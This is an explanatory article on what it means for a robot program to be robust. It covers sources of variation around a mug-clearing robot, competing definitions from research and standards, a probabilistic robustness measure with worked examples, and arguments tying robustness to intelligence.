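# Robustness as a design goal for robot programs: what it means and why researchers pursue it

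## What is a robot program, and what does it have to cope with?

A robot program is the software that runs a robot. It reads data from cameras, joint sensors and sometimes force sensors, chooses an action, and sends commands to the motors that turn the wheels, bend the arm or close the gripper. Roboticists call a program robust when it works reliably in nearly all the conditions the robot will encounter in use. A condition is anything that can vary between attempts at a task and affect the outcome, such as the height of the table, the state of the battery or the wording of the request.

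Much of the interest in robustness comes from how often a program works in a demonstration but fails the next day because, for example, the light has changed. The conditions of the demonstration suited the program, either by arrangement or by chance. The experiments in *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reproduced this failure on a real robot. The researchers recorded people demonstrating tasks under white light, trained programs on the recordings, and then changed the lighting. Under coloured light, the programs trained only on the original recordings failed in most attempts, even at the first step of reaching for the object.

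Dimming a room does not always darken the camera's image, though. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, ran four trained programs on a cheap robot arm at about 520 lux, roughly the level of a well-lit office, and again at about 45 lux. The programs put a ball in a basket in 20 of 40 attempts in the bright room and 19 of 40 in the dim one. The average brightness of the front camera's images fell by only 3%, most likely because the camera's automatic exposure made up the rest. So the change that breaks a program overnight must be one that the camera does not correct for. Glare and hard shadows are plausible candidates, but Cowling did not test them.

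### Sensing, deciding, moving

A wheeled robot with one arm might carry mugs from a table to a dishwasher. Companies already build similar robots. A 2026 review of robot capabilities by the research group Epoch AI describes a one-armed wheeled robot from Loki Robotics, which has also shown some dishwasher loading.

The mug robot's program runs in a loop. The cameras take a picture of the table, from which the program estimates where the nearest mug is and which way its handle points. The program chooses a movement, the motors carry out a small part of it, and the cameras take another picture. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes this cycle in its definition of machines that act on the physical world. In practice, several loops run inside one another. Assigning tasks can take minutes or hours, a policy (the part of the program that turns sensor readings into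 movements) works over seconds, and motor commands follow each other within milliseconds. Some fast reactions, such as tightening the grip when a mug begins to slip, skip the slower loops.

The way back from moving to sensing allows correction. Capuano, Pascal and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Learning*, give a simple version for an arm that follows a planned path. At every cycle the program compares where the gripper should be with where it is, and adds a correction in proportion to the gap:

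commanded velocity = planned velocity + k × (target position − measured position)

It then converts the result into speeds for the individual joints. If the gripper lags 2 cm behind the plan and k is 3 per second, the arm moves 6 cm per second faster, and the extra speed shrinks as the gap closes. An engineer has to tune k for each robot, which is harder when the gripper touches objects because the physics changes abruptly on contact.

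As the formula shows, this kind of feedback removes only the difference between the target and the measurement, so it cannot correct a wrong target. If the program has misjudged the mug's position from the picture, the loop will bring the gripper accurately to the wrong place. To correct that error, the robot has to keep looking while it reaches. Deepak Pathak, who heads the robotics company Skild AI, says that a person picking up a bottle likewise uses vision to "continuously correct" the movement (Fortune, 2025).

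### Rules written by hand, and trained policies

Engineers can write a policy as a set of rules. In December 2024 four university teams took robots to a competition in Västerås, Sweden, where the job was to cart plastic bottles and beakers to a dishwasher station and load them into the tray. Cáceres Domínguez, Iannotta and colleagues (2025), in *The First WARA Robotics Mobile Manipulation Challenge*, describe the entries. The team from Örebro University broke the loading into finding the rack, picking and placing, with a branch that retried a failed grasp. It assumed a single layer of objects in the bin. The team from Stockholm's Royal Institute of Technology assumed that cups and bottles would start upright on surfaces of known height, which ideally would be neither reflective nor white. (These were not pure rule systems. The Örebro robot, for one, used trained networks to estimate depth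 and to pick out objects in its images.)

If a robot program explicitly assumes that a mug is upright, anyone can predict that a mug lying on its side will violate that assumption. But a program makes many such assumptions, spread over many parts. Capuano and colleagues describe the usual design as a sequence of separate modules for sensing, mapping, planning and control. When the lighting changes or something covers a sensor, errors in one module compound in the modules after it.

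A trained policy replaces much of that line with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training adjusts these values until the outputs are close to the desired movements. The policy still depends on assumptions, but they are now in the training data, where nobody wrote them down. In Cowling's measurements, for example, the normally lit room matched the training recordings in lux, yet the front camera's colours there were further from the training images than its colours in the darkened room. An operator with a light meter would have wrongly expected the normally lit room to be the closer match.

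The most direct way to train a policy is imitation learning. People perform the task, usually steering the robot by remote control, and the network learns to produce the movements they made when the sensors gave similar readings. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review, adds video of people as another source of demonstrations. Cowling's policies learned their task from 50 demonstrations. Collecting demonstrations is slow because no archive on the internet records how hard to press on a mop or how best to grip a cup. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) follows one company, Tau, that gathers such recordings by selling inexpensive apartment cleaning done by remotely steered robots.

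Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The policy tries movements, a scoring rule written by the designers rewards good outcomes, and training makes the rewarded movements more likely. It is difficult to write a rule that captures what the designer wants, according to IEEE's *Robot Learning*. Training on a physical robot also takes a great many attempts, some of which damage the machine. Designers therefore do much of the training in simulation, using software that computes how a virtual robot and its surroundings would move. Current humanoid robots learned to walk largely through this method, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026). But simulators leave things out, and Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* lists friction, soft materials and quirks of lighting among the details that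 can make a task that is easy in simulation fail on hardware.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy in the form of a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers typically start with a network trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot demonstrations. This lets the robot handle requests that no engineer programmed it for. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that a VLA given the words "I'm thirsty" can generate the steps for fetching a drink. However, the wording of a request can also cause the robot to fail.

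### What can vary around a mug

The mug robot has to cope with variation in the scene and its objects, the sensors, the robot's own body, the instruction, and the people nearby.

The scene includes the mugs, their material and position, the clutter on the table and the lighting. If the office buys a polished table, each mug will have an upside-down reflection beneath it, and a policy trained only on matt tables may send the gripper towards the reflection instead of the mug. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), two policies each stacked blocks in 8 of 10 attempts on an ordinary surface but never succeeded on a mirrored tabletop.

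A sensor's readings can change even when the scene stays the same. Steam and grease collect on lenses near a dishwasher, and a cleaner can bump a camera and turn it on its mount. With the camera turned, the mug robot misjudges every mug's position by the same few centimetres and closes its gripper beside each one. Even a small turn can cause serious trouble. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that its policy completed 11 of 50 attempts after a camera was rotated by about 13 degrees, even though the policy had also been given reference demonstrations filmed from the new angle.

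The robot's body changes too, through worn finger pads, slack joints or a low battery. A wheeled robot with an arm has an extra weakness, because any error in the base's estimated position carries over to the arm. If a wheel slips on a wet floor and the robot stops 3 cm to the left of its estimated position, an arm that relies on that estimate reaches 3 cm to the left of the mug. In the *UniManip* (2026) tests with the arm on a mobile base, mismatches between base and arm caused most of the failed grasps.

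A robot program also has to interpret instructions, which people word in different ways. "Clear the table", "put the cups in the dishwasher" and "get rid of these" may all ask for the same thing, but they may not if one of the cups is still full. The robot may also confuse similar objects, such as a blue mug it was asked to bring and the turquoise one beside it. *ProgVLA* (2026) examined its failed attempts on a real robot and recommended more training in matching words to the right object among several similar ones.

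Of the conditions a robot program must cope with, people are the hardest to specify in advance. A colleague might reach for a half-finished coffee just as the gripper closes on it, and the arm knocks the hand or spills the drink. Capuano and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an obstacle that slides past an arm. A planner can work out a path around the obstacle beforehand if its speed is known, but if the speed fluctuates unpredictably, the practical remedy is to measure the distance at every cycle and steer away. Some designers avoid the problem by keeping people away from the robot. According to Epoch AI, Vulcan, an Amazon arm that picks and stows warehouse items, works in a zone without people.

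Changes from different groups can also occur together. Ten settings in each of the five groups would give 100,000 different situations, and some failures occur only when two things change at once, such as when the mug is glass and the sun is low.

### Why files and text are easier

Programs that handle only files or text also meet surprises, such as input that no designer foresaw and web pages that change without notice, but they receive a user's sentence exactly as typed. A robot program has to rely on sensor measurements, which *Physical AI* describes as incomplete, noisy, delayed and often out of step with one another. In the Swedish competition, for example, depth cameras gave unreliable distances for transparent bottles. Cameras cannot measure some quantities at all, such as grip force. In trials of *DexRoam* (2026), a two-armed mobile robot sometimes reached for a can of crisps in a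 way that looked right, but its fingers stopped tightening after light contact and the grip did not hold.

Some of the variation has no obvious source. Cowling ran the same policy through the same ten ball positions twice, ten minutes apart, because of an operator's mistake. The policy succeeded seven times in each run, but the outcomes matched at only six of the ten positions, about as many as expected by chance.

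A robot's actions also change what its sensors pick up next. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of test tasks, includes two that begin where a failed attempt ended. In one, the cup still stands on the table beside an empty gripper. In the other, it lies on its side, so the robot can't pick it up the way it would an upright cup. A policy's own error can thus produce a scene that its training never covered. Early errors can also prevent later steps. The *DexRoam* robot sometimes failed to push a chair far enough under a table, which left the robot too far away to close the laptop on top. Software that edits files also changes its own surroundings, but it can often restore a saved copy, whereas a robot that smashes a mug can't undo the damage.

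Finally, the world keeps changing while the program computes. If a colleague slides a mug along the table at half a metre per second and the program takes a fifth of a second to process an image, the mug moves 10 cm in that time and the gripper reaches for the wrong place. Epoch AI uses the same distance to explain why moving around is easier for robots than handling things, because a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. Driving and reaching more slowly reduces the errors caused by the robot's own motion, but not those caused by the colleague moving the mug.

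## What does it mean to call a robot program robust?

People who use the word "robust" agree that a robust robot program copes with change, but they disagree about which changes it must cope with and how well. The everyday definition, that a robust program works reliably in nearly all the conditions it will meet in use, doesn't specify either.

In an influential early account, *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (1986) listed robustness among the requirements for a robot that would eventually roam the laboratory's offices. If some sensors fail, the robot should rely on those that still work. If its surroundings change drastically, it should still manage "some modicum of sensible behavior" instead of freezing or wandering about. Ideally, it should also keep working well when parts of its processors develop faults.

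These demands are not equally strict. Brooks wanted the robot to keep working through a processor fault, but he would accept much less after a drastic change in its surroundings. A mug robot caught in a power cut could meet his standard by setting down the mug it holds and staying still. He complained that earlier builders had mostly guarded against losing a sensor, for example by pairing sonar, which measures distance fairly well but direction poorly, with infrared, which does the reverse. Brooks offered no scale for robustness, and *Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021) points out that he neither tested nor measured it in his paper.

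### Events that nobody planned for

Other definitions of robustness concern situations that designers did not anticipate. Sussman (2007), in *Building Robust Systems*, calls a system robust if it behaves acceptably in more situations than its designers anticipated. He complains that engineers fit software so tightly to one job that a small change in the job forces a large change in the software. Davis, in *Robustness and Transparency in Intelligent Systems*, a paper on automating a future space station, defines robustness as the ability to deal with unanticipated events, meaning those for which nobody has worked out a response beforehand.

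Davis's example comes from the second space shuttle flight. A small particle blocked a nozzle in the unit that drew water out of one of the three fuel cells, and the cell slowly flooded. A meter had been reading high since before launch, but the controllers took this for a familiar quirk. When the cell began to carry less of the electrical load, they considered flushing it but shut it down instead, because the chemical inside might have solidified and blocked a line that all three cells shared. About an hour later, engineers realised that pressure in the idle cell could become uneven, letting gas cross from one side to the other and perhaps explode. The eventual remedy was to restart the cell with its supply valves closed, so that it used up the gas left inside.

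Nobody had planned for this sequence. The engineers got through it because they knew how a fuel cell works, and Davis wanted computers to reason in the same way. The expert systems of his day instead relied on rules of thumb, such as one linking fatigue, fever and a sore throat in a college student to mononucleosis. These programs cannot determine whether a patient who almost fits a rule fits it closely enough. A slightly unusual case can therefore make their performance collapse, which is why engineers call them brittle.

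Davis also explains why correct software is not enough. Verification can show that a program matches its specification, but an unanticipated event is by definition missing from the specification. A program for handling mugs could satisfy its specification and still fail when someone leaves a mug upside down.

Taken literally, though, a definition based on surprise favours designers who expect very little. Suppose one team plans only for ceramic mugs and finds that its robot also copes with paper cups, while another team plans for both. By Sussman's definition, only the first team's program is robust, even though the two robots behave identically. Surprise is also hard to test for, because a tester who thinks of a situation has already anticipated it. The definition still serves as a warning that no list of test conditions will contain everything the robot meets.

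### What the standards require

In *Engineering robust intelligent robots*, Hall, Alhaj Ali and colleagues (2010) describe a robust robot as one that works in all types of situations and conditions, not just in one environment, with no reference to what its designers expected. They propose designing for bad conditions, with cameras that see by day and night and equipment that withstands rain and snow. They report that many prototypes had shown an idea was scientifically feasible, but few had become robust products.

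Software engineers have a more modest definition. A shared vocabulary published by three technical standards bodies (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2017) defines robustness as the degree to which a system can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". The word "degree" is useful because it allows one program to be more robust than another. But the rest of the wording suits a web form better than a robot. A polished table is an ordinary piece of furniture, not an invalid input or a stressful environment, yet it can still stop a robot from stacking blocks.

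ISO/IEC (2021) defines robustness more broadly for artificial intelligence, as the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". These circumstances include hardware failure and unfamiliar data. The software quality website arc42 quotes nearly the same wording from a related standard, with "functional correctness" in place of performance.

No robot could pass a test that covered "any circumstances", including fires. The word "maintain" causes a subtler problem, because a program that performs badly everywhere still maintains its level of performance. A draft standard on statistical testing (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes one method that measures how far performance drops between expected and unexpected conditions and counts the system as robust if the drop stays under a threshold. Suppose one mug-clearing program succeeds in 40% of attempts in the laboratory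 and 39% in real offices, while another succeeds in 98% and 88%. With a limit of five percentage points, only the first program passes, even though the second clears more than twice as many mugs in the offices. The draft does treat robustness as something to measure in addition to ordinary performance, so a buyer would need to see both results.

Engineers also disagree about whether a robust system may lose any performance. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of an online guide to systems engineering, collects definitions, one of which rules out any degradation or loss of function. ATIS's *system robustness*, an entry in a telecommunications glossary, covers a system that keeps working despite faulty parts, even if it may perform worse until someone corrects the faults. A mug robot that slows to half speed after losing a camera is robust only by the telecommunications definition.

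### Robust in what respect, and to what?

Much of this disagreement goes away once people specify which feature of a system must persist and which perturbations it must survive. The mathematician Erica Jen argued in *Stable or Robust? What's the Difference?* (2003) that calling a system robust makes no sense without first naming both. A perturbation is a change that a tester deliberately makes to one condition to see whether performance survives.

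For the mug robot, the feature might be that every mug reaches the dishwasher, that the job takes less than ten minutes, or that no mug breaks. The perturbation might be a dimmer room or a loose wheel. In dim light, the robot could slow down and take twenty minutes but still deliver every mug unbroken. It would then be robust to dimness in delivery and breakage but not in speed. Robustness to one kind of trouble also implies little about robustness to another. Prorok and colleagues observe that even the best-designed complex networks, which withstand random component failures, can be remarkably fragile under deliberate attack.

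The ISO/IEC draft defines robustness broadly but follows the same principle in practice. Developers have to specify the perturbations first, then document the intended operating conditions, the expected response, and a threshold for passing. They should test perturbations separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations.

### Putting a number on "nearly all"

The formula below illustrates one way to make the everyday definition precise, but no standard prescribes it.

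Let c stand for one condition that the robot may meet, such as a glass mug on a polished table in evening light, and let s(c) be the program's chance of success in that condition. It has to be a chance, not a yes or no, because outcomes vary even when nobody changes anything on purpose, as they did between Cowling's two identical runs. Let D be the spread of conditions that the robot meets in use, with common conditions counting for more than rare ones. Robustness at level t is then

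R(t) = probability, over c drawn from D, that s(c) ≥ t

R(t) is the share of conditions in which the program's success rate, s(c), is at least t. Average success is the mean of s(c) over D, and the worst case is the lowest s(c) in D.

Suppose program A succeeds 95% of the time in every condition. Program B succeeds every time in 90% of conditions and half the time in the other 10%, so it also averages 95% (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50%).

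| Measure | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 95% | 95% |
| Robustness at t = 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Robustness at t = 0.9 | 100% | 90% |
| Robustness at t = 0.99 | 0% | 90% |
| Worst case | 95% | 50% |

Customers would notice the difference between A and B even though their average success rates are the same. Suppose each program worked in ten offices, one of which had the mirrored tabletops that give B trouble. A would leave about one mug in twenty undone in every office, while B would work reliably in nine offices and fail half the time, every day, in the tenth.

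B can still be the better buy if the tenth office knows that the tabletops cause the trouble, because it can then buy tablecloths and B will never fail. The office has no similar remedy for A, because A's failures do not depend on any condition the office could change.

How much does a good average guarantee? Less than one might expect. Call the average m. Conditions that fall short of t contribute less than t each, and the rest contribute at most 1, so m can be no larger than R(t) + (1 − R(t)) × t. Rearranging gives

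R(t) ≥ (m − t) / (1 − t)

With m = 0.95 and t = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5, so a program that averages 95% success might reach 90% in only about half of its conditions.

The worst case is the stricter alternative. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found no consensus on the definitions, but they write out one common version for reinforcement learning. Ordinarily, a designer looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The robust version supposes that the world might respond to the robot's movements in any of several ways, which form a set U, and looks for the policy that does best when the least favourable of them holds:

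maximise over policies [ minimum over U of expected total reward ]

Some researchers train policies against such worst cases. But a definition based on the worst case depends on which conditions U includes. If U includes a room in total darkness, every program that relies on ordinary cameras has a worst case close to zero, and the measure no longer separates good programs from bad ones. If U excludes darkness, whoever chose U has decided that darkness does not matter. "Nearly all" avoids this problem by allowing programs to fail in a few hopeless conditions, but someone must then specify how many.

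### How to flatter a program

The choice of t can reverse a ranking. At t = 0.9, A beats B by 100% to 90%, but at t = 0.99, B still scores 90% and A scores zero. A company selling either program could truthfully report only the level that favours it. One way to prevent this is to publish R(t) for a whole range of levels. The area under the curve of R(t) from t = 0 to t = 1 equals the program's average success, which is the same for A and B even though their curves have different shapes.

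"Nearly all" also needs a number, for the share of conditions in which the program must reach the required level. Even 99% may not be enough. If conditions vary from mug to mug, a robot that handles 200 mugs a day will meet a condition outside that 99% about twice a day.

Another, less obvious way to improve the score is to describe the conditions coarsely. Suppose that B has trouble with glass mugs, and that one mug in ten is glass in every room of a building. If a tester records results by type of mug, B reaches the 0.9 level for 90% of the mugs. If the tester records them by room instead, B succeeds 95% of the time in each room and scores 100%. Both calculations are correct, but the second hides the weakness by averaging the glass mugs with the others. Describing conditions too finely also causes trouble, because if every outcome became certain, each s(c) would be 0 or 1, and R(t) would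 just equal average success. Anyone who reports robustness therefore has to state what counted as one condition.

The choice of D matters at least as much, and calling the conditions "real-world" does little to specify it. A program might succeed with 98% of ceramic mugs and 80% of glass ones. In an office where 5% of the mugs are glass, its robustness at 0.9 is 95%. In a bar where 70% are glass, the same program's robustness is 30%. The ISO/IEC draft gives a similar example from speech recognition, where a system designed for equal numbers of male and female speakers performs differently when 80% of its users are men.

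A designer can also raise the score by narrowing the operating domain, the stated range of conditions for which the robot is intended. The draft separates behaviour in unusual conditions inside that range from behaviour outside it. For a German speech recogniser, background noise might be inside the range and Austrian German outside it. A narrow domain is not wrong in itself, and a robot for matt tables and ceramic mugs may be exactly what a canteen needs. But D in the formula is the spread of conditions that the robot meets in use, even if its maker would prefer a different one. If the maker advertises the robot for "any office", D should include glass mugs and mirrored tables, even if the manual excludes them.

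### What the remaining failures cost

R(t) also leaves out what happens when the program fails. Two programs might each fail with 5% of mugs, one by leaving them on the table and the other by dropping and breaking them. After 1,000 mugs, the first program would have left 50 for someone to carry to the dishwasher, while the second would have broken 50. A third program that dropped only 1% of mugs would still break ten. Most offices would probably prefer the first program to the third, although it fails five times as often.

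Engineers have a standard way to take this into account. One definition of risk listed by ISO/IEC/IEEE is the combination of an event's probability and its consequence, and a common version multiplies the two. A buyer can do the same for failures under each condition, but it is hard to put different kinds of consequences, such as a broken mug and a scalded hand, on the same scale.

Designers try to limit the consequences of failure through graceful degradation. Performance declines gradually as conditions get worse, and a robot that can no longer do the whole job still does something useful, or at least harmless. Brooks's "modicum of sensible behavior" is an early statement of the idea. He built his control system in layers partly so that if a more advanced layer produces nothing in time, a simpler one still produces sensible behaviour. The mug robot might slow down when its view gets hazy,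 then handle only the mugs it can see clearly, then park and call someone.

The value of R(t) at a single level t does not capture graceful degradation. With t set at 0.9, a program that succeeds 89% of the time in steam and one that never succeeds in steam both miss the threshold. The whole curve of R(t) would show the difference, but not whether the mug was left standing or ended up on the floor when the program failed.

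### Reliability and other related properties

A robot program is reliable if it succeeds repeatedly under the same conditions. A robot that lifts the same white mug from the same marked spot a thousand times in a row is reliable, but it is not robust if it misses when the mug is 5 cm to the left. Calvert (2026), in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, describes a reliability test in which a humanoid robot opened one door 32 times in a row from a standing start in about five minutes. The run is good evidence that the robot can reliably open that door, but weak evidence that it can open others. In the formula, s(c) measures reliability in one condition, and R(t) is the share of conditions in which the program is reliable enough.

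Sources disagree about how robustness relates to reliability. ISO/IEC (2023) cited a quality model that includes robustness in reliability, whereas Alexis (2020), in *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy*, treats reliability as part of robustness. Readers comparing papers need to check which term includes the other in each.

Generalisation means performing well on cases that were absent from training. If the mug robot learned from demonstrations with blue mugs and then picks up a striped one, it has generalised. Robustness means performing well under the conditions of use, whether or not they appeared in training. If a company trained a policy on every mug in its building, the policy would not have to generalise to new mugs to be robust there. Another policy might generalise to teapots that nobody asks it to carry and still fail whenever the battery runs low. In practice, generalisation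 and robustness overlap heavily, because training data rarely cover everything that happens in use. Researchers call the gap between training and use a distribution shift.

Fault tolerance is the ability to keep working when parts break. For example, if the camera on the mug robot's wrist fails, the robot finishes the table using the camera on its head. The telecommunications glossary defines robustness as fault tolerance alone, while Brooks treated fault tolerance as only one part of it. If the conditions a program must handle include the state of the robot's own sensors and body, fault tolerance is robustness to faults, and it matters more when faults are more common.

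Resilience is harder to separate from robustness because researchers define the two terms differently. For Calvert, resilience means responding well once a task has started to go wrong, as when someone bumps the arm, the mug falls on its side, and the robot picks it up with a different grip. Robustness means that a light push or a change in daylight does not upset the task in the first place. Prorok and colleagues, writing about teams of robots, call a system robust if it withstands disturbances of an expected kind and size without changing its structure, and resilient if it reorganises or adapts to survive shocks that nobody modelled.

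The two accounts classify one of Calvert's demonstrations differently. A humanoid robot was pulling a door open while a person interfered, and it retried five times before it got through. Calvert counts this as resilience, but the programmers had written the retries in advance, so by the other account it looks more like robustness. Alexis treats robustness as one ingredient of resilience, along with redundancy (spare capacity and backups) and resourcefulness (finding new ways to use what is left). A draft vocabulary from ISO/IEC (2024) defined resilience as the ability to provide the required capability in adversity, and noted that the requirement may be different in adversity. Under all these definitions, the formula counts an attempt that goes wrong, recovers and finishes the task as a success.

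ISO/IEC/IEEE define safety as the expectation that a system will not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. A mug robot that stops whenever a person comes within two metres may be very safe but almost useless in a busy kitchen. A robot that clears every table in every light, but occasionally knocks a hand reaching for a coffee, is robust at clearing tables but not safe. People still confuse the two terms. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez found four uses of "safe" in reinforcement learning, and one of them, consistent performance in various conditions, is close to robustness. Another use refers to maximising reward while keeping a separate cost, such as the number of collisions, below a fixed limit. This use separates safety from robustness, because clearing more mugs can never make up for breaking the limit.

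### When a program ought to react

A robust robot program should be unaffected by some changes and adjust to others. If a cloud passes over the sun, the gripper should follow the same path to the mug. But if someone slides the mug 10 cm to the right, the gripper needs a different path, because the old one would make it close on air. People sometimes describe robustness as being unaffected by change, which is right only for changes like the first.

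The ISO/IEC draft calls output stable if it stays the same under a given perturbation, and treats stability as only one of the responses a developer might want. For some changes, the output should shift within limits. For example, if a program judges the mood of a text, swapping two neighbouring letters should not change its judgment, and adding a cheerful phrase should not lower its confidence that the text is positive by more than a small amount. Similarly, a robot should make the same movement for "bring me the blue mug" and "fetch the blue mug, please", but a different one for "bring me the white mug". Some current models respond very little to their instructions, and they would score very well on a test that varies only the politeness of the request.

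Some proposed measures can lead to this mistake. The same draft suggests entropy, a measure of how uncertain a program's output is, as a sign of robustness, with lower values across all predictions suggesting a more robust system. But a policy that ignores its cameras and always reaches for the same spot with complete confidence would have zero entropy. Measuring task success avoids this problem, as long as the tests include changes that call for a different action. Otherwise, an arm replaying one recorded movement with its cameras unplugged would pass every lighting test if the mug always stood in the same place.

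## Why do researchers want robustness, and how good are their reasons?

Making a robot program robust can take years longer than making it work once, and researchers give different reasons for doing it. Some believe that coping with varied conditions is part of being intelligent. Others want to know whether a method works at all outside a prepared room. Companies that sell robots want robustness because they can't rearrange their customers' homes or send an engineer with every machine, and because a heavy arm can hurt someone. These reasons support different kinds of robustness, and one can accept some and reject others.

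### Coping with change as part of intelligence

In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks recalls that around 1984 he and several other researchers grew unhappy with how robots dealt with the real world and began to rethink how to organise intelligence. One of their requirements was that intelligence should produce robust behaviour even when sensors are uncertain, surroundings are unpredictable and the world keeps changing. By that standard, a robot that plans brilliantly but gets stuck when someone moves a chair lacks part of intelligence.

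Brooks argued for this view from evolution. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) dates the first single-celled life to about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish to about 550 million years ago, and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. Evolution thus took almost three billion years to get from cells to fish. Brooks concluded from this timeline that language, expert knowledge and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce.

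The same dates could also mean that progress sped up because symbols had arrived, in which case researchers can skip the early stages and start with symbols. Brooks replied that robots built around symbols performed worse than robots built up from sensing and moving. That was a fair point in 1990, but the evidence has changed. Newman (2026) observes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that nearly all the visible progress in AI is now in work done inside a computer, while robots are still mostly confined to test facilities and demonstration videos. Brooks was right that moving around and reacting is harder for engineers. But programs have acquired language and expert knowledge without first learning to cross a room, so the order of evolution turned out to be a poor guide to the order engineers must follow. An early reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, had already argued that AI research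 doesn't need robots, and proposed software environments such as operating systems and databases as an additional place to study agents.

There is a definition of intelligence that doesn't depend on having a body but still gives variety a central place. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through definitions by psychologists and found that many described an individual who pursues goals in surroundings that nobody could fully anticipate. They summed this up as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts, and then turned it into a formula:

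Υ(π) = sum over all μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, described by how likely it is to take each action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment. It includes the goal, because the environment hands out rewards for good results.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
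- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth.
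- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many. They gave simple environments more weight to reward agents that prefer simple explanations, a preference most people regard as sensible.

Legg and Hutter's example of a low scorer is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its V was very high in chess but low everywhere else, so its total is tiny, and they rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. They point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Most roboticists have seen a robot fail in much the same way after a small change in its surroundings, such as a moved lamp.

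However, the formula is a weighted sum, so, as with an average success rate, good results in some environments can mask failures in others. Legg and Hutter say that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments, and this is true, because failing completely in a 5-bit environment can lower the score by as much as 1/32. But failing in a 30-bit environment lowers it by at most a billionth, and simple environments aren't necessarily the common ones. Suppose it takes 20 more bits to describe an office with mirrored tables than one with matt tables. The mirrored office then has about a millionth of the weight, even if one customer in ten has mirrored tables. A mug robot could fail at all of those customers' offices with almost no effect on its score. A buyer would want to weight conditions by how often they occur, as the definition of robustness in terms of conditions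 of use does.

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real robot either, because no program can compute K in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls this the measure's major downside. Legg and Hutter acknowledge it and say they wanted to define intelligence, not to provide a test. Their definition has remained influential, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) says its emphasis on varied tasks and environments distinguishes it from an earlier definition based on maximising reward.

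Robustness also doesn't guarantee intelligence. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees through frost, sunshine and open windows, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. The same is true of some of Brooks's own robots. Tom and Jerry, described in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, were toy cars with four sensors, each of which could detect only whether something was near. Their whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. They wandered about, avoided obstacles and chased moving objects without hitting them. This is impressive behaviour for so little computation, but it doesn't show much intelligence. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) agreed with Brooks that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that a creature can go only so far without concepts.

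Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a thermostat would score close to zero, like Deep Blue, because it copes with many kinds of weather but has only one goal. This also means that robustness at a single task counts for little. A robot could clear mugs reliably in every office in the world and still not be very intelligent. So the argument from intelligence is irrelevant to a canteen that only needs clean mugs, but it is a good one for researchers who want to build a generally intelligent robot, since a program that works only under narrow conditions can't be generally intelligent.

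### What a prepared room hides

According to Brooks, two projects between 1969 and 1972 shaped the next twenty years of research on vision, robotics and AI. One was Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It received a goal by teletype and drove from room to room, going around large blocks and wedges or pushing them into position. Its main sensor was a black-and-white television camera. A separate computer analysed the pictures and added what it found to a description of the world in formal logic. A planning program called STRIPS then worked out a sequence of actions, and other programs broke the actions down into movements.

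The researchers had carefully prepared the rooms to make it easier for Shakey to see. The rooms held only blocks and wedges, so there were few kinds of object to recognise. The walls were one colour, the lighting was good, and dark rubber baseboards stood out against a lighter floor, which made it easy to find the corners where two walls met the floor. Shakey estimated its position from the movement of its wheels, and it needed the corners to correct the error that built up as it drove. Each block had a different colour on each face, so its edges were easy to find, and there were so few blocks that one rarely hid another. Brooks wrote that about twenty years later, no mobile robot working in a more general environment, such as an office, had yet matched everything Shakey did.

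The other project was at MIT, where a camera and a robot arm copied an arrangement of white wooden blocks against a black background. By Brooks's account, the programs would have failed with curved objects, rough surfaces or uncontrolled lighting. The demonstration still encouraged the belief that a computer could extract a complete three-dimensional description of the world from a picture. Other researchers then wrote programs for imaginary worlds of blocks, assuming someone could connect them to the real world without much difficulty. Vision researchers tried to produce complete descriptions, and planning researchers wrote programs that assumed those descriptions would be available. After a while it became clear that sensors can't supply a perfect model of the world.

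If this history is right, the prepared rooms made Shakey look better than it was and also led many people who never worked with the robot to misjudge which problems remained. But Brooks was arguing for a rival approach when he wrote this history, so it is best read as one participant's account of a dispute.

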